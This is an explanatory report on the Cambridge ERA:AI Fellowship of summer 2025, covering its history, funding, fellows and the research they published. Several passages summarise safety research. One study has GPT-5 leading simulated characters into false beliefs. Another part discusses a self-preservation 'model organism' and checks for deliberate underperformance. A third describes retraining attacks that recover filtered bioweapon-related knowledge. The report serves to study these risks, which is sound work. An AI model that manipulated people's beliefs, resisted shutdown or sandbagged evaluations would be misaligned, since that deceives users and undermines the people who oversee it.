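# The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, Summer 2025

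## What was the 2025 fellowship, and how did it differ from 2024?

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship is a paid research programme in Cambridge, UK, for people who want to work on reducing risks from advanced AI. ERA, a Cambridge non-profit, runs it. Each fellow works on a research project with advice from a mentor, who is an outside expert on the subject, and a research manager, an ERA staff member who helps with scoping and planning. The summer 2025 edition had 30 fellows and ran for eight weeks, from 29 June to 24 August. Most of the public record of its terms comes from announcements ERA wrote before the summer began. These show what ERA offered, but are only indirect evidence of what each fellow got.

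### From existential risks to AI

Nandini Shiralkar founded ERA in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge, and it has run a fellowship every summer since. It was first called the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), then the Existential Risk Alliance, and now just ERA. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and in the early years each fellowship covered several of these risks. In 2023, ERA had groups for AI safety, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear weapons, plus a miscellaneous one. It took about 30 junior researchers from more than 600 applications and paid them at a rate of £31,200 a year.

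In 2024 ERA dropped every subject except AI. In its call for applications, ERA explained only that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". In the comments, former staff asked for a better reason. ERA replied that Cambridge had exceptional AI talent, that ERA had close partners at the university, and that its alumni in AI had done especially well.

Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows in 2023, was not persuaded by ERA's reasons for narrowing to AI. He pointed out that the university's AI centres had been there for years, so they could hardly explain the change in 2024. He added that the university also had a centre for existential risk in general, so by the same logic ERA should have stayed broad. A former research manager for climate change thought Cambridge's real advantage was that people from different risk fields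 met there, and that London might suit a purely AI programme better. Both also doubted ERA's interpretation of its alumni record.

The climate manager still tentatively favoured the switch, because junior people could find more jobs in AI safety than in the other fields. This seems a stronger case than ERA's because the job market, unlike the location of the university's research centres, had changed recently. Von Knebel, too, thought AI openings had grown faster than nuclear or climate openings over the previous year.

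### The three tracks

ERA divided the 2025 fellows into three tracks. It defines them most fully in *About the Fellowship*, which describes a later edition of the fellowship. The project titles in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* illustrate the questions the 2025 fellows worked on.

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave safely and resist misuse. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and finding ways to keep control of a system whose objectives may differ from its operator's. One 2025 project studied whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify.

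AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and agreements that steer how AI is built and used. ERA includes regulation, international cooperation and the internal rules of AI companies in the field. One 2025 fellow studied which of the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification tools would carry over to AI. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

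Technical AI governance is the technical work that governance depends on. A rule about dangerous models does little if officials cannot measure what a model can do or check its developer's claims. ERA lists auditing, monitoring, technical standards and the oversight of computing hardware under this track. One question from 2025 was whether transparency reports can help outsiders monitor the safety of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time) after release.

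A fellow's listed track is only a rough guide to their work. ERA put a project on safety frameworks for future AI firms under technical AI safety, although it sounds like governance. It put one on a "model organism" of self-preservation, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted trait in order to study it, under technical governance.

### Pay, housing and selection

ERA offered a salary of £34,125 a year, prorated to the length of the programme. For eight weeks, that comes to £5,250, or about £656 a week before tax. Fellows also got free housing together at Emmanuel College, Cambridge. ERA covered travel and meals during working hours and helped with visas. Each fellow was to have a desk in its office and weekly guidance from a mentor, and in special cases ERA would provide extra money to help someone change career.

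The fellowship also had a programme of events, which ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts at more than 30 speakers and more than 15 workshops over the eight weeks. ERA's *Join the Team*, a hiring document, gives a slightly smaller total of "30+" for speakers and workshops together. By either of ERA's own counts, fellows could attend several sessions a week on top of their research.

Applications closed on 8 April 2025. Candidates answered essay-style questions, and those who passed had two stages of interviews, with results due by late April. ERA read applications as they arrived and made offers as soon as it found people it wanted, so early applicants had an advantage. The only formal requirement was to be at least 18.

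After accepting fellows, ERA worked out the details of their projects with them and matched them with mentors. It was therefore choosing people for their promise more than for finished research proposals. The planning and matching took up part of the time between the offer and the first day, which was about two months for someone accepted in late April.

### Meridian

The fellows' desks were probably at Meridian, a shared office in central Cambridge. In the 2024 discussion, ERA said that its team and fellowship were based there, along with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and various independent AI safety projects. The Hub runs courses and research programmes for students and others who want to enter the field. Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, whose volunteers study risks from biotechnology, also gave its project members free use of the office. Meridian's events calendar lists the local effective altruism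 group as the host of a weekly co-working session there.

Meridian also ran its own programmes. In April 2025, Meridian and the AI Safety Hub invited around 30 researchers to Cambridge for a week to turn their ideas into grant proposals, and listed ERA alumni among the people they hoped would attend. By that July, Cambridge AI Safety Hub described itself as "housed under Meridian Cambridge". A fellow who worked in this building would have shared it with many of the people who work on AI safety professionally in Cambridge, which helps in a field where many jobs and collaborations start with an introduction.

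The 2025 fellows probably worked at Meridian too, but this is an inference from the year before. In its call for that summer, ERA promised a desk at "our office in central Cambridge" without naming the building. Von Knebel believed that ERA and its predecessor had always been at Meridian, and ERA still describes its premises as a co-working space in the centre of town, so a move between the two summers would be surprising.

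### What changed from 2024

The 2024 fellowship is the natural comparison because it was the first to focus only on AI. The best source for its size is ERA's *Our Fellows*, which lists 28 people. The page is undated, but it includes Carson Ezell, whom ERA elsewhere calls a 2024 fellow.

| | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 July to 23 August | 29 June to 24 August |
| Pay rate | £34,125 a year | £34,125 a year |
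| Housing | Emmanuel College | Emmanuel College |
| Application deadline | 5 April | 8 April |
| Interview stages in the call | One | Two |
| Tracks named in the call | None | Three |
| University partners named in the call | Three | None |
| Fellows on the roster | 28 | 30 |

Fellows received almost the same package in 2025 as in 2024. ERA had raised the pay rate by about 9% between 2023 and 2024 but didn't change it for 2025, so after inflation the 2025 cohort earned slightly less than the 2024 cohort.

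ERA advertised technical AI governance as a track in 2025 but not in 2024, although the 2024 roster already had a "Technical Governance" group of 11, the largest of that year's three. The 2024 call referred to AI safety and governance in general. Its research suggestions were organised around four kinds of danger from a Center for AI Safety report: malicious use, competitive races to build AI, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. The 2025 advertising let people apply with technical governance in mind, where applicants in 2024 would have learned of the category later, if at all. The group shrank slightly in 2025, to nine.

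ERA also changed how it described the people it wanted. In 2024 it said that anyone could apply but that the fellowship "might be most useful to students" and people early in their careers. ERA dropped that sentence from its 2025 call and asked for "proactive individuals from a wide range of subject areas". On the student jobs site Handshake, however, it advertised the 2025 fellowship to "researchers and entrepreneurs" and added that it was particularly keen on early-career researchers, PhD students, and students of subjects such as law and engineering. ERA may have tailored that wording to the site's readers, but it was plainly still looking for students, even though it no longer presented the fellowship as mainly for them.

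The second interview appears to have been new in 2025, since the 2024 call mentioned only that successful applicants would be "invited to interview". An extra interview gives the selectors more evidence, which matters when they have no project proposal to judge, but neither call gives details of what the interviews tested.

ERA's 2025 call named no partner institutions. In 2024, ERA had said it was working with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab, all at the University of Cambridge, and had used two of those partnerships to justify narrowing its focus to AI. The partnerships may have ended or continued informally, or the mention of them may have been cut in editing, so the 2024 list can't be assumed to apply to 2025.

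### The grants

Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the fellowship. After supporting the 2024 edition, it recommended £1,876,458 for two fellowship programmes on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. It did not specify which two fellowships. Summer 2025 is very likely one of them, and the conference is presumably the Technical AI Governance Forum that ERA held in 2025.

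Sources differ on the size of the 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* lists £809,000, as does Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance*, a record kept by the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship*, a third-party copy of the funder's text, lists £611,738 and includes a note that the amount was "updated in April 2025".

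The grant clearly shrank, and £611,738 is the best available figure for its final size, though it comes second-hand. Good Ventures equates £809,000 with $1,015,101, about $1.25 to the pound, and the £611,738 in Longterm Wiki's copy converts to dollars at exactly that rate. Open Philanthropy's own page, however, lists £809,000 beside $832,814, which at the same rate would be only about £664,000. It seems that someone at the funder had already lowered the dollar figure without changing the pounds. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the reduction. In the same month it also revised its grant for the 2023 fellowship, which now stands at £661,720 in Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*, so this may have been a general correction of its accounts.

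The later grant was about 3.1 times the revised 2024 sum (and 2.3 times the original one), but it had to pay for two fellowships and a conference, while the 2024 money was for a single summer fellowship. Some of the increase, perhaps most of it, therefore paid for additional programmes. Without the budget for each part, it is impossible to tell whether the summer fellowship in Cambridge became more expensive to run.

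Dividing the grant by 30 fellows would be just as misleading. Pay for the 2025 cohort, at £5,250 each, comes to £157,500, or about 8% of the grant. The rest had to cover housing, meals, travel and staff, and all the costs of the second fellowship and the conference. No breakdown has been published.

A different grant may also have covered part of the cost. According to Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs*, Open Philanthropy recommended £717,807 over three years for Meridian in September 2024, to pay for its office and staff and for events and fellowships there. If ERA's fellows worked at Meridian, that money helped support them too.

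### Later editions

ERA has since lengthened the programme to ten weeks. C2D3, the university's data-science centre, advertised the summer 2026 edition in its notice *ERA* as running from 6 July to 11 September. The winter 2027 edition is scheduled for 18 January to 26 March, with the same three tracks. ERA expects 30 to 35 fellows, so the cohort has hardly grown since 2024. In a 2026 job advert, ERA also planned to bring back biosecurity through a second summer fellowship on the overlap between AI and biology.

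ERA's description of the ideal applicant has moved further in the direction it took in 2025. It now says the fellowship is especially valuable for researchers "at any career stage" and for professionals from fields such as security, law and economics. ERA still holds two rounds of interviews, and it also contacts the references of everyone who reaches the second round. About a fifth of applicants reach the first round.

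The biggest change for fellows is the pay. ERA offers £10,000 for the ten weeks of winter 2027, or £1,000 a week, which is 52% more than the £656 a week of 2025. But it no longer provides housing, and says it took housing costs into account when it set the stipend. A 2027 fellow will be worse off than a 2025 fellow who lived free at Emmanuel College if rent and bills exceed the difference of about £344 a week, or roughly £1,490 a month. This comparison ignores tax and a year and a half of inflation, and a short winter let in Cambridge could use up a good part of the difference.

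## Who were the fellows, and who guided their work?

ERA's final roster for summer 2025 lists 30 fellows: nine in technical AI safety, nine in technical AI governance and twelve in AI governance. An earlier version, apparently posted before the summer, lists only 26. It omits Tanya Bas, Eugene Kim, Christina Krawec and Jan Króliński, perhaps because they accepted late. Every count below uses the final roster. The fellows seem to have written their own biographies (one entry in the earlier version switches from "she" to "my Ph.D."), so the descriptions may be slightly too favorable.

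### Backgrounds

At least 11 of the 30 fellows were students: three undergraduates, three master's students and five doctoral students. ERA had advertised for students on Handshake. About as many fellows already had careers in industry, law, government or policy. Jasmijn Remmers, a data analyst at Google who was finishing a master's degree at Oxford, belonged to both groups.

The fellows' backgrounds varied widely. Samuel Ratnam was about to start his second year of computer science and philosophy at Oxford. Adam Dionne was a doctoral student in applied physics at Harvard, where he modelled the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes. Shefali Agrawal had been an American diplomat in Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Tajikistan. Krawec, a specialist in nuclear safeguards, had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency and founded a company that analyses satellite images. Gökhan Önel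 had spent 13 years at Meta, most recently as a head of data analytics whose team supported its legal and compliance work. A single course would not have suited all five, so it made sense for ERA to rely on individual supervision.

According to their biographies, at least 15 fellows, about half the cohort, had already worked, trained or organised in AI safety or AI governance. Chris Leong had helped build the field in Australia and completed several training programmes. Gatlen Culp, an undergraduate at MIT, was a contractor for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Puria Radmard was co-leading a research team at Meridian with funding from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced models. Some of these fellows would surely have stayed in the field without ERA, which makes it harder to credit the fellowship with their later careers.

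Others were changing careers. Kyle O'Brien had been an engineer at Microsoft for five years and did research on nights and weekends. He lost his job there earlier in 2025 and had been pursuing AI safety full time since.

The fellows had impressive credentials, although ERA had said in its 2025 call that it cared about "much more than just credentials". Eight had studied or were studying at Oxford or Cambridge, and several others had been at MIT, Harvard, Stanford or Princeton. Three (Ben Slater, Jake Charnock and Liam Epstein) came through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the Cambridge institutes that ERA had named as partners in 2024. The partnership with the centre seems to have continued, since ERA still listed it on its home page around August 2025, together with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

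### The spread of projects

The 30 fellows had 28 projects, because two pairs of technical safety fellows shared one. The titles fall roughly into these groups:

| Theme | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour and evaluation | 10 | Manipulation, influence operations, removing dangerous knowledge |
| Regulation and oversight | 8 | The EU AI Act, outside access to models, emergency response |
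| Chips and export controls | 3 | China's chipmaking machines, enforcement of export rules |
| US-China relations | 3 | Chinese institutions' approach to AI risk, routes to an agreement |
| Other | 4 | Terrorists' use of AI, automation of jobs, AI advisers |

Most fellows in the largest group wanted to find out what models can do or why they behave as they do. Slater set out to assess whether language models use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, to manipulate people. Ratnam worked on automatically finding differences between two models and describing them in terms a person can understand. Brandon Sayler worked on forecasting when AI agents would gain certain pivotal abilities.

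The regulation group's topics were more varied. Króliński studied how the EU's AI Office and the national authorities divide the work of applying the AI Act. Bart Kubiak asked whether AI agents could be legal persons, and Agrawal looked at how the US government could bring in AI security experts quickly.

Three projects dealt with the chip industry. Patrick Fitz surveyed China's efforts to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Aytunç İlhan, who worked at ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines, studied the governance of AI chips in a politically divided world. Epstein asked whether export controls could be enforced with the help of "qui tam" law, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

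More projects involved China than the table shows. Fitz's project could equally well be listed under US-China relations, and so could James Zhang's work on emergency responses to frontier AI risks, which had a title in both English and Chinese. Zhang was about to leave for Tsinghua University in Beijing to work on US-China cooperation.

ERA described the programme as "focused on catastrophic AI risk mitigation", but it interpreted this loosely. Kim's project was a benchmark for testing whether models violate the US Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. Jacob Schaal's was an index of how exposed different jobs are to automation. Both projects deal with real harms, but not ones the AI safety field would usually call catastrophic.

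Each of these subjects included projects from more than one track. Slater and Remmers both studied whether models can influence people, but ERA put Slater under technical AI safety and Remmers under technical governance. It put Krawec's verification project under AI governance, although elsewhere it treats verification as technical governance. İlhan's chip project was in technical governance, while the other two chip projects were in AI governance.

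ERA may have sorted fellows partly by their skills. Their training explains some of the placements better than their topics do. İlhan had a degree in electrical engineering, whereas Fitz had studied international affairs and Epstein had come from an institute for the ethics and governance of AI. Dionne, a physicist, had a project on safety frameworks that ERA filed under technical safety.

### From acceptance to symposium

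In its 2025 call, ERA promised weekly mentoring and help from research managers but did not explain how either would work. The details come from a call for new staff in September 2025, a month after the fellowship ended, and from ERA's answers to applicants for winter 2027. The staff call is the better guide to 2025 because ERA had had less time to change its practices.

ERA now starts by scoping the project in a short "research onboarding", in which it learns about a fellow's background, goals and early ideas and decides what kind of expertise would help most. Epstein's project shows that something similar happened in 2025. The earlier version of the roster listed it as "Leveraging Global Dependence on the U.S. AI Stack", a broad question about American power. By the final version, it had become the much narrower question about qui tam law.

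Under the current rules, fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match and ERA does not guarantee a particular mentor. In the September 2025 document, a programme manager was responsible for ensuring that every fellow had an external mentor before the first day.

Mentor and fellow then talk once a week, currently for an hour. The mentor comments on the research, suggests reading, introduces possible collaborators, and advises on whether and where to publish. ERA can sometimes find extra advisers for a project that spans several fields. If the calls were also an hour long in 2025, a fellow who never missed one would have had about eight hours with their mentor over the summer. That is enough time to catch a bad research question early, but not to supervise experiments or drafts closely.

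Most of the remaining help had to come from research managers. In September 2025, ERA wanted managers who could help fellows find projects and advise them on planning, methods and publication. It counted opinions about which research agendas deserved priority as a bonus. Each manager would oversee up to 15 projects, so two could have covered the 28 projects of 2025. A full-time manager with 15 projects would have had at most two hours and forty minutes a week for each. The real figure would be lower, since managers also helped with workshops and kept up relations with mentors.

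Fellows now finish the programme by presenting their work at a research symposium and submitting a written output. The 2025 programme probably included a symposium too, because ERA listed it among the routine duties of its operations staff that September. The written output can now be a policy brief, a working paper, a technical report, code, or a strategy for founding an organisation. If the 2025 rules were as flexible, a fellow could have completed the programme without writing an academic paper.

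### Who the mentors were

The title page of *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), by ERA fellow Schaal, lists Herbie Bradley as mentor and Nandini Shiralkar, ERA's founder, as research manager. It gives only the London School of Economics as Schaal's affiliation, but the paper's subject matches his project on ERA's roster, and both use Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI often struggles with what people find easy.

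Bradley had helped run the programme in 2022 and was a mentor in 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Cambridge working on large language models. His background is closer to the method of Schaal's paper, which has language models score thousands of work tasks, than to labour economics. Shiralkar, the head of the organisation, was a research manager for at least one fellow.

Charnock's supervisors are harder to identify. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) thanks ERA for its "financial and intellectual support" but doesn't name a mentor or research manager. Stephen Casper of MIT, a co-author, and Alan Chan, whom the paper thanks for comments, were both ERA mentors in 2024. Either might have mentored Charnock, but their 2024 roles are weak evidence of that. Casper had also written another paper with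 O'Brien in 2025, so he could have joined this one through O'Brien.

O'Brien, a co-author of the paper, was a technical safety fellow, Charnock was in AI governance, and May Dixit of the technical governance track gave comments, so one project drew on all three tracks. Some fellows were also experienced supervisors. Radmard was a mentor at Meridian, and Schaal had been a research manager at another AI governance fellowship. For fellows like these, other fellows may have been as useful as an hour a week with an outside expert.

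ERA said in September 2025 that it drew the other mentors from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google DeepMind and RAND, an American policy research institute, but it did not say which cohort this list described. ERA's *2024 Mentors* covers only 2023 and 2024, and in its 2025 call ERA told applicants to treat previous mentors only as an indication.

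The 2024 group had 16 members, including a retired vice-admiral who had commanded the US Seventh Fleet, two law teachers and five PhD students. ERA evidently valued knowledge of the subject over seniority. If it did the same in 2025, someone like Önel could have had a mentor with far less work experience than he had.

### Events and the Technical AI Governance Forum

Talks and workshops took up a good part of the summer. If every speaker ERA counts for 2025 had a separate session, there was on average more than one talk or workshop per working day. Fellows who went to everything would have had noticeably less time for research. Social events included punting, pub trips, escape rooms and karaoke. ERA has also organised an AI policy event at the House of Lords and a networking event with a RAND research centre, but it gives no dates for these, so they may belong to other years.

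The largest event on the fellowship's subject was probably the Technical AI Governance Forum. ERA's home page advertised it for Saturday 16 August 2025, eight days before the fellowship ended, and ERA later confirmed that it took place that year. Its length and location are less certain. ERA also mentions "a full 2-day technical AI governance conference in London", without a name or date. This could be the same event, continuing on the Sunday, or a later conference. The forum would have suited the nine technical governance fellows, who should have had results to discuss by then.

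ERA also co-organised the Vegas AI Security Forum, held on 7 August, in the sixth week of the fellowship. AI Security Forum planned it for about 200 people at a Las Vegas casino, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON, to cover subjects such as protecting model weights from theft. The event was separate from the Cambridge programme, but organising it must have taken some of the staff's time away from the fellows.

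## What research did the fellows publish?

At least five papers by 2025 fellows came out between August 2025 and June 2026. Kyle O'Brien was an author of two, and Jacob Schaal, Jake Charnock, James Zhang and Ben Slater each wrote or led one. Fellows may have published other work, because policy briefs, code and strategy documents are harder to trace than papers. In December 2025, ERA's publicity still highlighted nine pieces of research by fellows from 2023 and 2024 and none from 2025, although three of the five papers were out by then.

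### Which jobs could AI automate?

Most measures of how exposed a job is to AI start from what current systems can do, so they date quickly. Schaal tried to build one from a theory of what AI finds easy. It takes four factors from an essay by Ege Erdil on Moravec's paradox:

- Performance variance is how much trained workers differ in how well they do a task. Evolution had little time to perfect recent skills such as mathematics, so people vary widely in them, and a machine has less to beat.
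- Data abundance is how many digital examples of the task exist for a model to learn from.
- Tacit knowledge is the judgement and intuition that people pick up through experience and struggle to put into words.
- The algorithmic efficiency gap is the human brain's remaining advantage over artificial neural networks, for instance in handling objects or reading a social situation.

Schaal took about 19,000 task descriptions, covering more than 900 occupations, from the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database. Three language models (o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each task 0, 1 or 2 on every factor, where 2 means most automatable. The prompt defines each score and gives a sample task for it. Debugging software gets a 2 for data abundance because programmers have posted many examples online. A task gets a 0 for tacit knowledge if it requires a lot of it, and a 0 for the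 efficiency gap if the brain has a large advantage.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, where tasks that O\*NET classes as core count double:

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + DA + TK + AG) / Σ w

Here w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other task, and the letters in brackets stand for the four factors in the order above. Schaal also averages the three models' results.

The table below shows the arithmetic for an imaginary plumber with only two tasks. The 0 for pipe repair comes from a sample in Schaal's prompt, and the other scores are made up.

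| Task | Weight | PV | DA | TK | AG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing pipes (core) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Writing cost estimates | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The plumber's score is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 1.5) / 3 = 1.0, the middle of the scale. A real plumber has more manual tasks than this and would probably score lower.

Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers came near the top of the index, and riggers and power-line installers near the bottom. Exposure tended to rise with pay. Pharmacy technicians were also in the top five, which Schaal suspects is an error. Gemini gave technicians of every kind, including library and forest technicians, much higher exposure scores than the other two models did, apparently because of the job title. Gemini also returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks.

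Schaal compared the index with an earlier one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who estimated whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. The two indices have a correlation of 0.72, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Schaal treats this as validation of the method, and it does suggest that language models' scores stay fairly stable when the prompt changes.

It doesn't show that either index predicts job losses. For both, language models read the same government task descriptions and chose from a few levels, so both could share any mistakes such models tend to make about work. Neither score contains information about employment. A worker in a highly exposed job might lose it, or might get more done and earn more, depending on whether AI replaces people in that job or helps them.

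Evidence on that has to come from employment records. Schaal cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other work. This may be because younger workers have had less time to acquire tacit knowledge. But the study measured exposure with Eloundou's index, and Schaal did not repeat the analysis with the new index.

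The high correlation also makes the index look less original. Schaal aimed to measure how automatable work is in principle, but the index largely matches one designed around GPT-4. Schaal also checks the index against Erdil's predictions, and the highest-scoring fields are the ones Erdil had expected AI to automate early. This check is nearly circular because the index consists of Erdil's own four factors.

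ERA can take more credit for this paper than for any other from the cohort. Schaal wrote it alone, on the project ERA had listed, and credited an ERA mentor and research manager on the title page. It appeared in October 2025, about two months after the fellowship. Schaal was also finishing a master's degree in economics that summer, which may have supplied some of the groundwork.

### How much access do outside testers need?

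AI companies often let outside groups test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, before releasing it. The testers usually have limited time and can do little more than ask the model questions and read its answers. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

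Charnock and colleagues proposed an answer based on expert consultation and a survey of companies' evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open models, rather than on experiments. They sorted the kinds of access they found into three levels.

| Level | What testers can do | What the company tells them | Time | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model before release, read its reasoning, turn off safety filters | System prompt, broad training topics, safeguards in use | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
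| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities of its words | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

To estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer, a tester with black-box access has to ask the question many times and count. With grey-box access, the tester can look at the model's probabilities directly and get a more precise estimate from fewer attempts. They can also train the model further to see whether it can still do what it refuses to do. White-box access lets them look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. However, the case for white-box testing comes from open models,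 because outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a closed one.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a company's decision to release a model depends on the test results. It interprets AL1 as the minimum the EU code requires. Companies had been giving outside testers less time than AL1 calls for. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a week or less. For AL2, the paper cites cases in which companies granted parts of the package, but no company that granted all of it. The levels are therefore better read as an interpretation of the code than as a description of current practice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code is open to other interpretations and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

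Deeper access carries greater security risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internal workings might help someone reconstruct some of its parameters. Testers who work for several companies could also unintentionally pass secrets between them. The paper's remedies include keeping the model on the company's servers, giving testers temporary accounts and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. These measures take staff time, and a longer test may delay a release, but the paper doesn't estimate the staff time or the delay.

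The paper nevertheless concludes that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that grey-box access brings "more significant security risks" than black-box access. AL2 excludes some of the more revealing kinds of grey-box access but includes the word probabilities, which the paper identifies as a possible leak. The conclusion is plausible if the safeguards work and are cheap enough, but the paper doesn't establish either.

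Charnock and O'Brien both list ERA as their affiliation, and the paper thanks everyone in the summer 2025 cohort. The other three authors came from MIT and two policy organisations. The paper, which came out in January 2026, discusses the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the team must have kept working on it after the fellowship ended. ERA evidently supported the project from early on, but was not responsible for all of it.

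### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien's other paper is about open-weight models. Developers usually add safeguards near the end of training, and anyone who downloads the model can undo them with a few hundred more training steps, each of which is one update to the model's parameters (the numbers it learns). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it works better to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it.

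They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to remove biology material that might be relevant to weapons. They first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. A small language model could then review those documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the team skipped this review and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

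The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer got 46% right. The team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a version that never showed the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this second version. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

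The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Circuit breaking, the main alternative, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. It failed quickly even when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

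Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when the prompt contained it, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been filtered out. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence the team tried withstood further training combined with passages containing the answer. Training on deliberately false biology brought no clear benefit. The paper also suggests that filtering works better for precise facts than for general behaviour such as toxic language, for which other researchers had found mixed results.

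O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and someone who can run one could easily run it for longer. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, since the test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, but how much data an attacker would need is unknown. The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained to hold conversations. The result is therefore strong evidence that filtering can hold up longer than earlier safeguards, but much weaker evidence that it would protect a frontier model.

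Most of this work probably predates the fellowship. According to both versions of the roster, the first apparently from before the summer, O'Brien had recently finished a contract with EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. Every author belongs to EleutherAI, the Institute or Oxford, and O'Brien is listed under EleutherAI. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. The paper came out in August 2025, within about nine weeks of the fellowship's first day, which left little time to design the filters, train the models and attack them.

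The paper lists ERA as a partial funder of O'Brien and acknowledges discussions with five other 2025 fellows: May Dixit, Kateryna Halstead, Zhang, Aytunç İlhan and Samuel Ratnam. ERA probably helped most with the final weeks of writing and with publicity; an unnamed fellow in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* praises its help in promoting the work. ERA's share of the work can't be determined more exactly without dated records of the experiments.

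O'Brien's listed ERA project, "Deep Forgetting", would instead leave the dangerous text in the training data but adjust the model to be worse at predicting it, in the hope that the model would unlearn the subject. No paper on the project appears to be public.

### Two papers that took longer

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) recommends that regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for models that cross a danger threshold. Zhang lists both Tsinghua University and the ERA Fellowship as affiliations, and shared the main work equally with three co-authors. The version for a June 2026 conference covers a New York law signed in December 2025, so the team was still revising the paper at least four months after the fellowship.

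*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make characters in a simulated building believe something by moving people and objects rather than by talking. When the belief had to be false, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and human participants about 55%. The other five models did worse than the humans.

Slater did only part of this work at ERA, where two co-authors, John Burden and Winnie Street, supervised him. He did the rest during his doctorate, with funding from a UK research council. At least some of the final experiments took place after the summer, because they include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not been released before then. ERA's support may have got the project started, but Slater was already a doctoral student working on AI evaluation, so he might well have done something similar anyway.

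### How plans changed

Schaal kept close to the listed project, but the other fellows' published work moved further from the roster.

| Fellow | Project on the roster | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Schaal | An automation index based on Moravec's paradox | The same |
| Charnock | Mandating access to frontier models | Describing levels of access |
| Zhang | Emergency response to frontier AI risks | Prevention and early warning in China |
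| Slater | How models use theory of mind to manipulate | Whether models can plan actions that change beliefs |
| O'Brien | Making a model unlearn during training | Filtering training data, and Charnock's paper |

Some of these changes made the claims more modest. "Manipulation" suggests that a model wants to mislead someone, whereas Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to create and measured whether they could. They say their results don't show when a model would try to deceive someone without being told to. Zhang's paper moved from response to prevention, and Zhang and colleagues compare its subject to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

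Liam Epstein switched to qui tam law early enough for ERA's roster to record the change. Of the 26 fellows who appear on both versions of the roster, only he has a different title on the second. At least three of the published projects also changed, so most of the rethinking seems to have happened later, once fellows were doing the research. A roster title therefore shows what a fellow planned to study, and even Epstein's updated title doesn't prove that he finished a paper.

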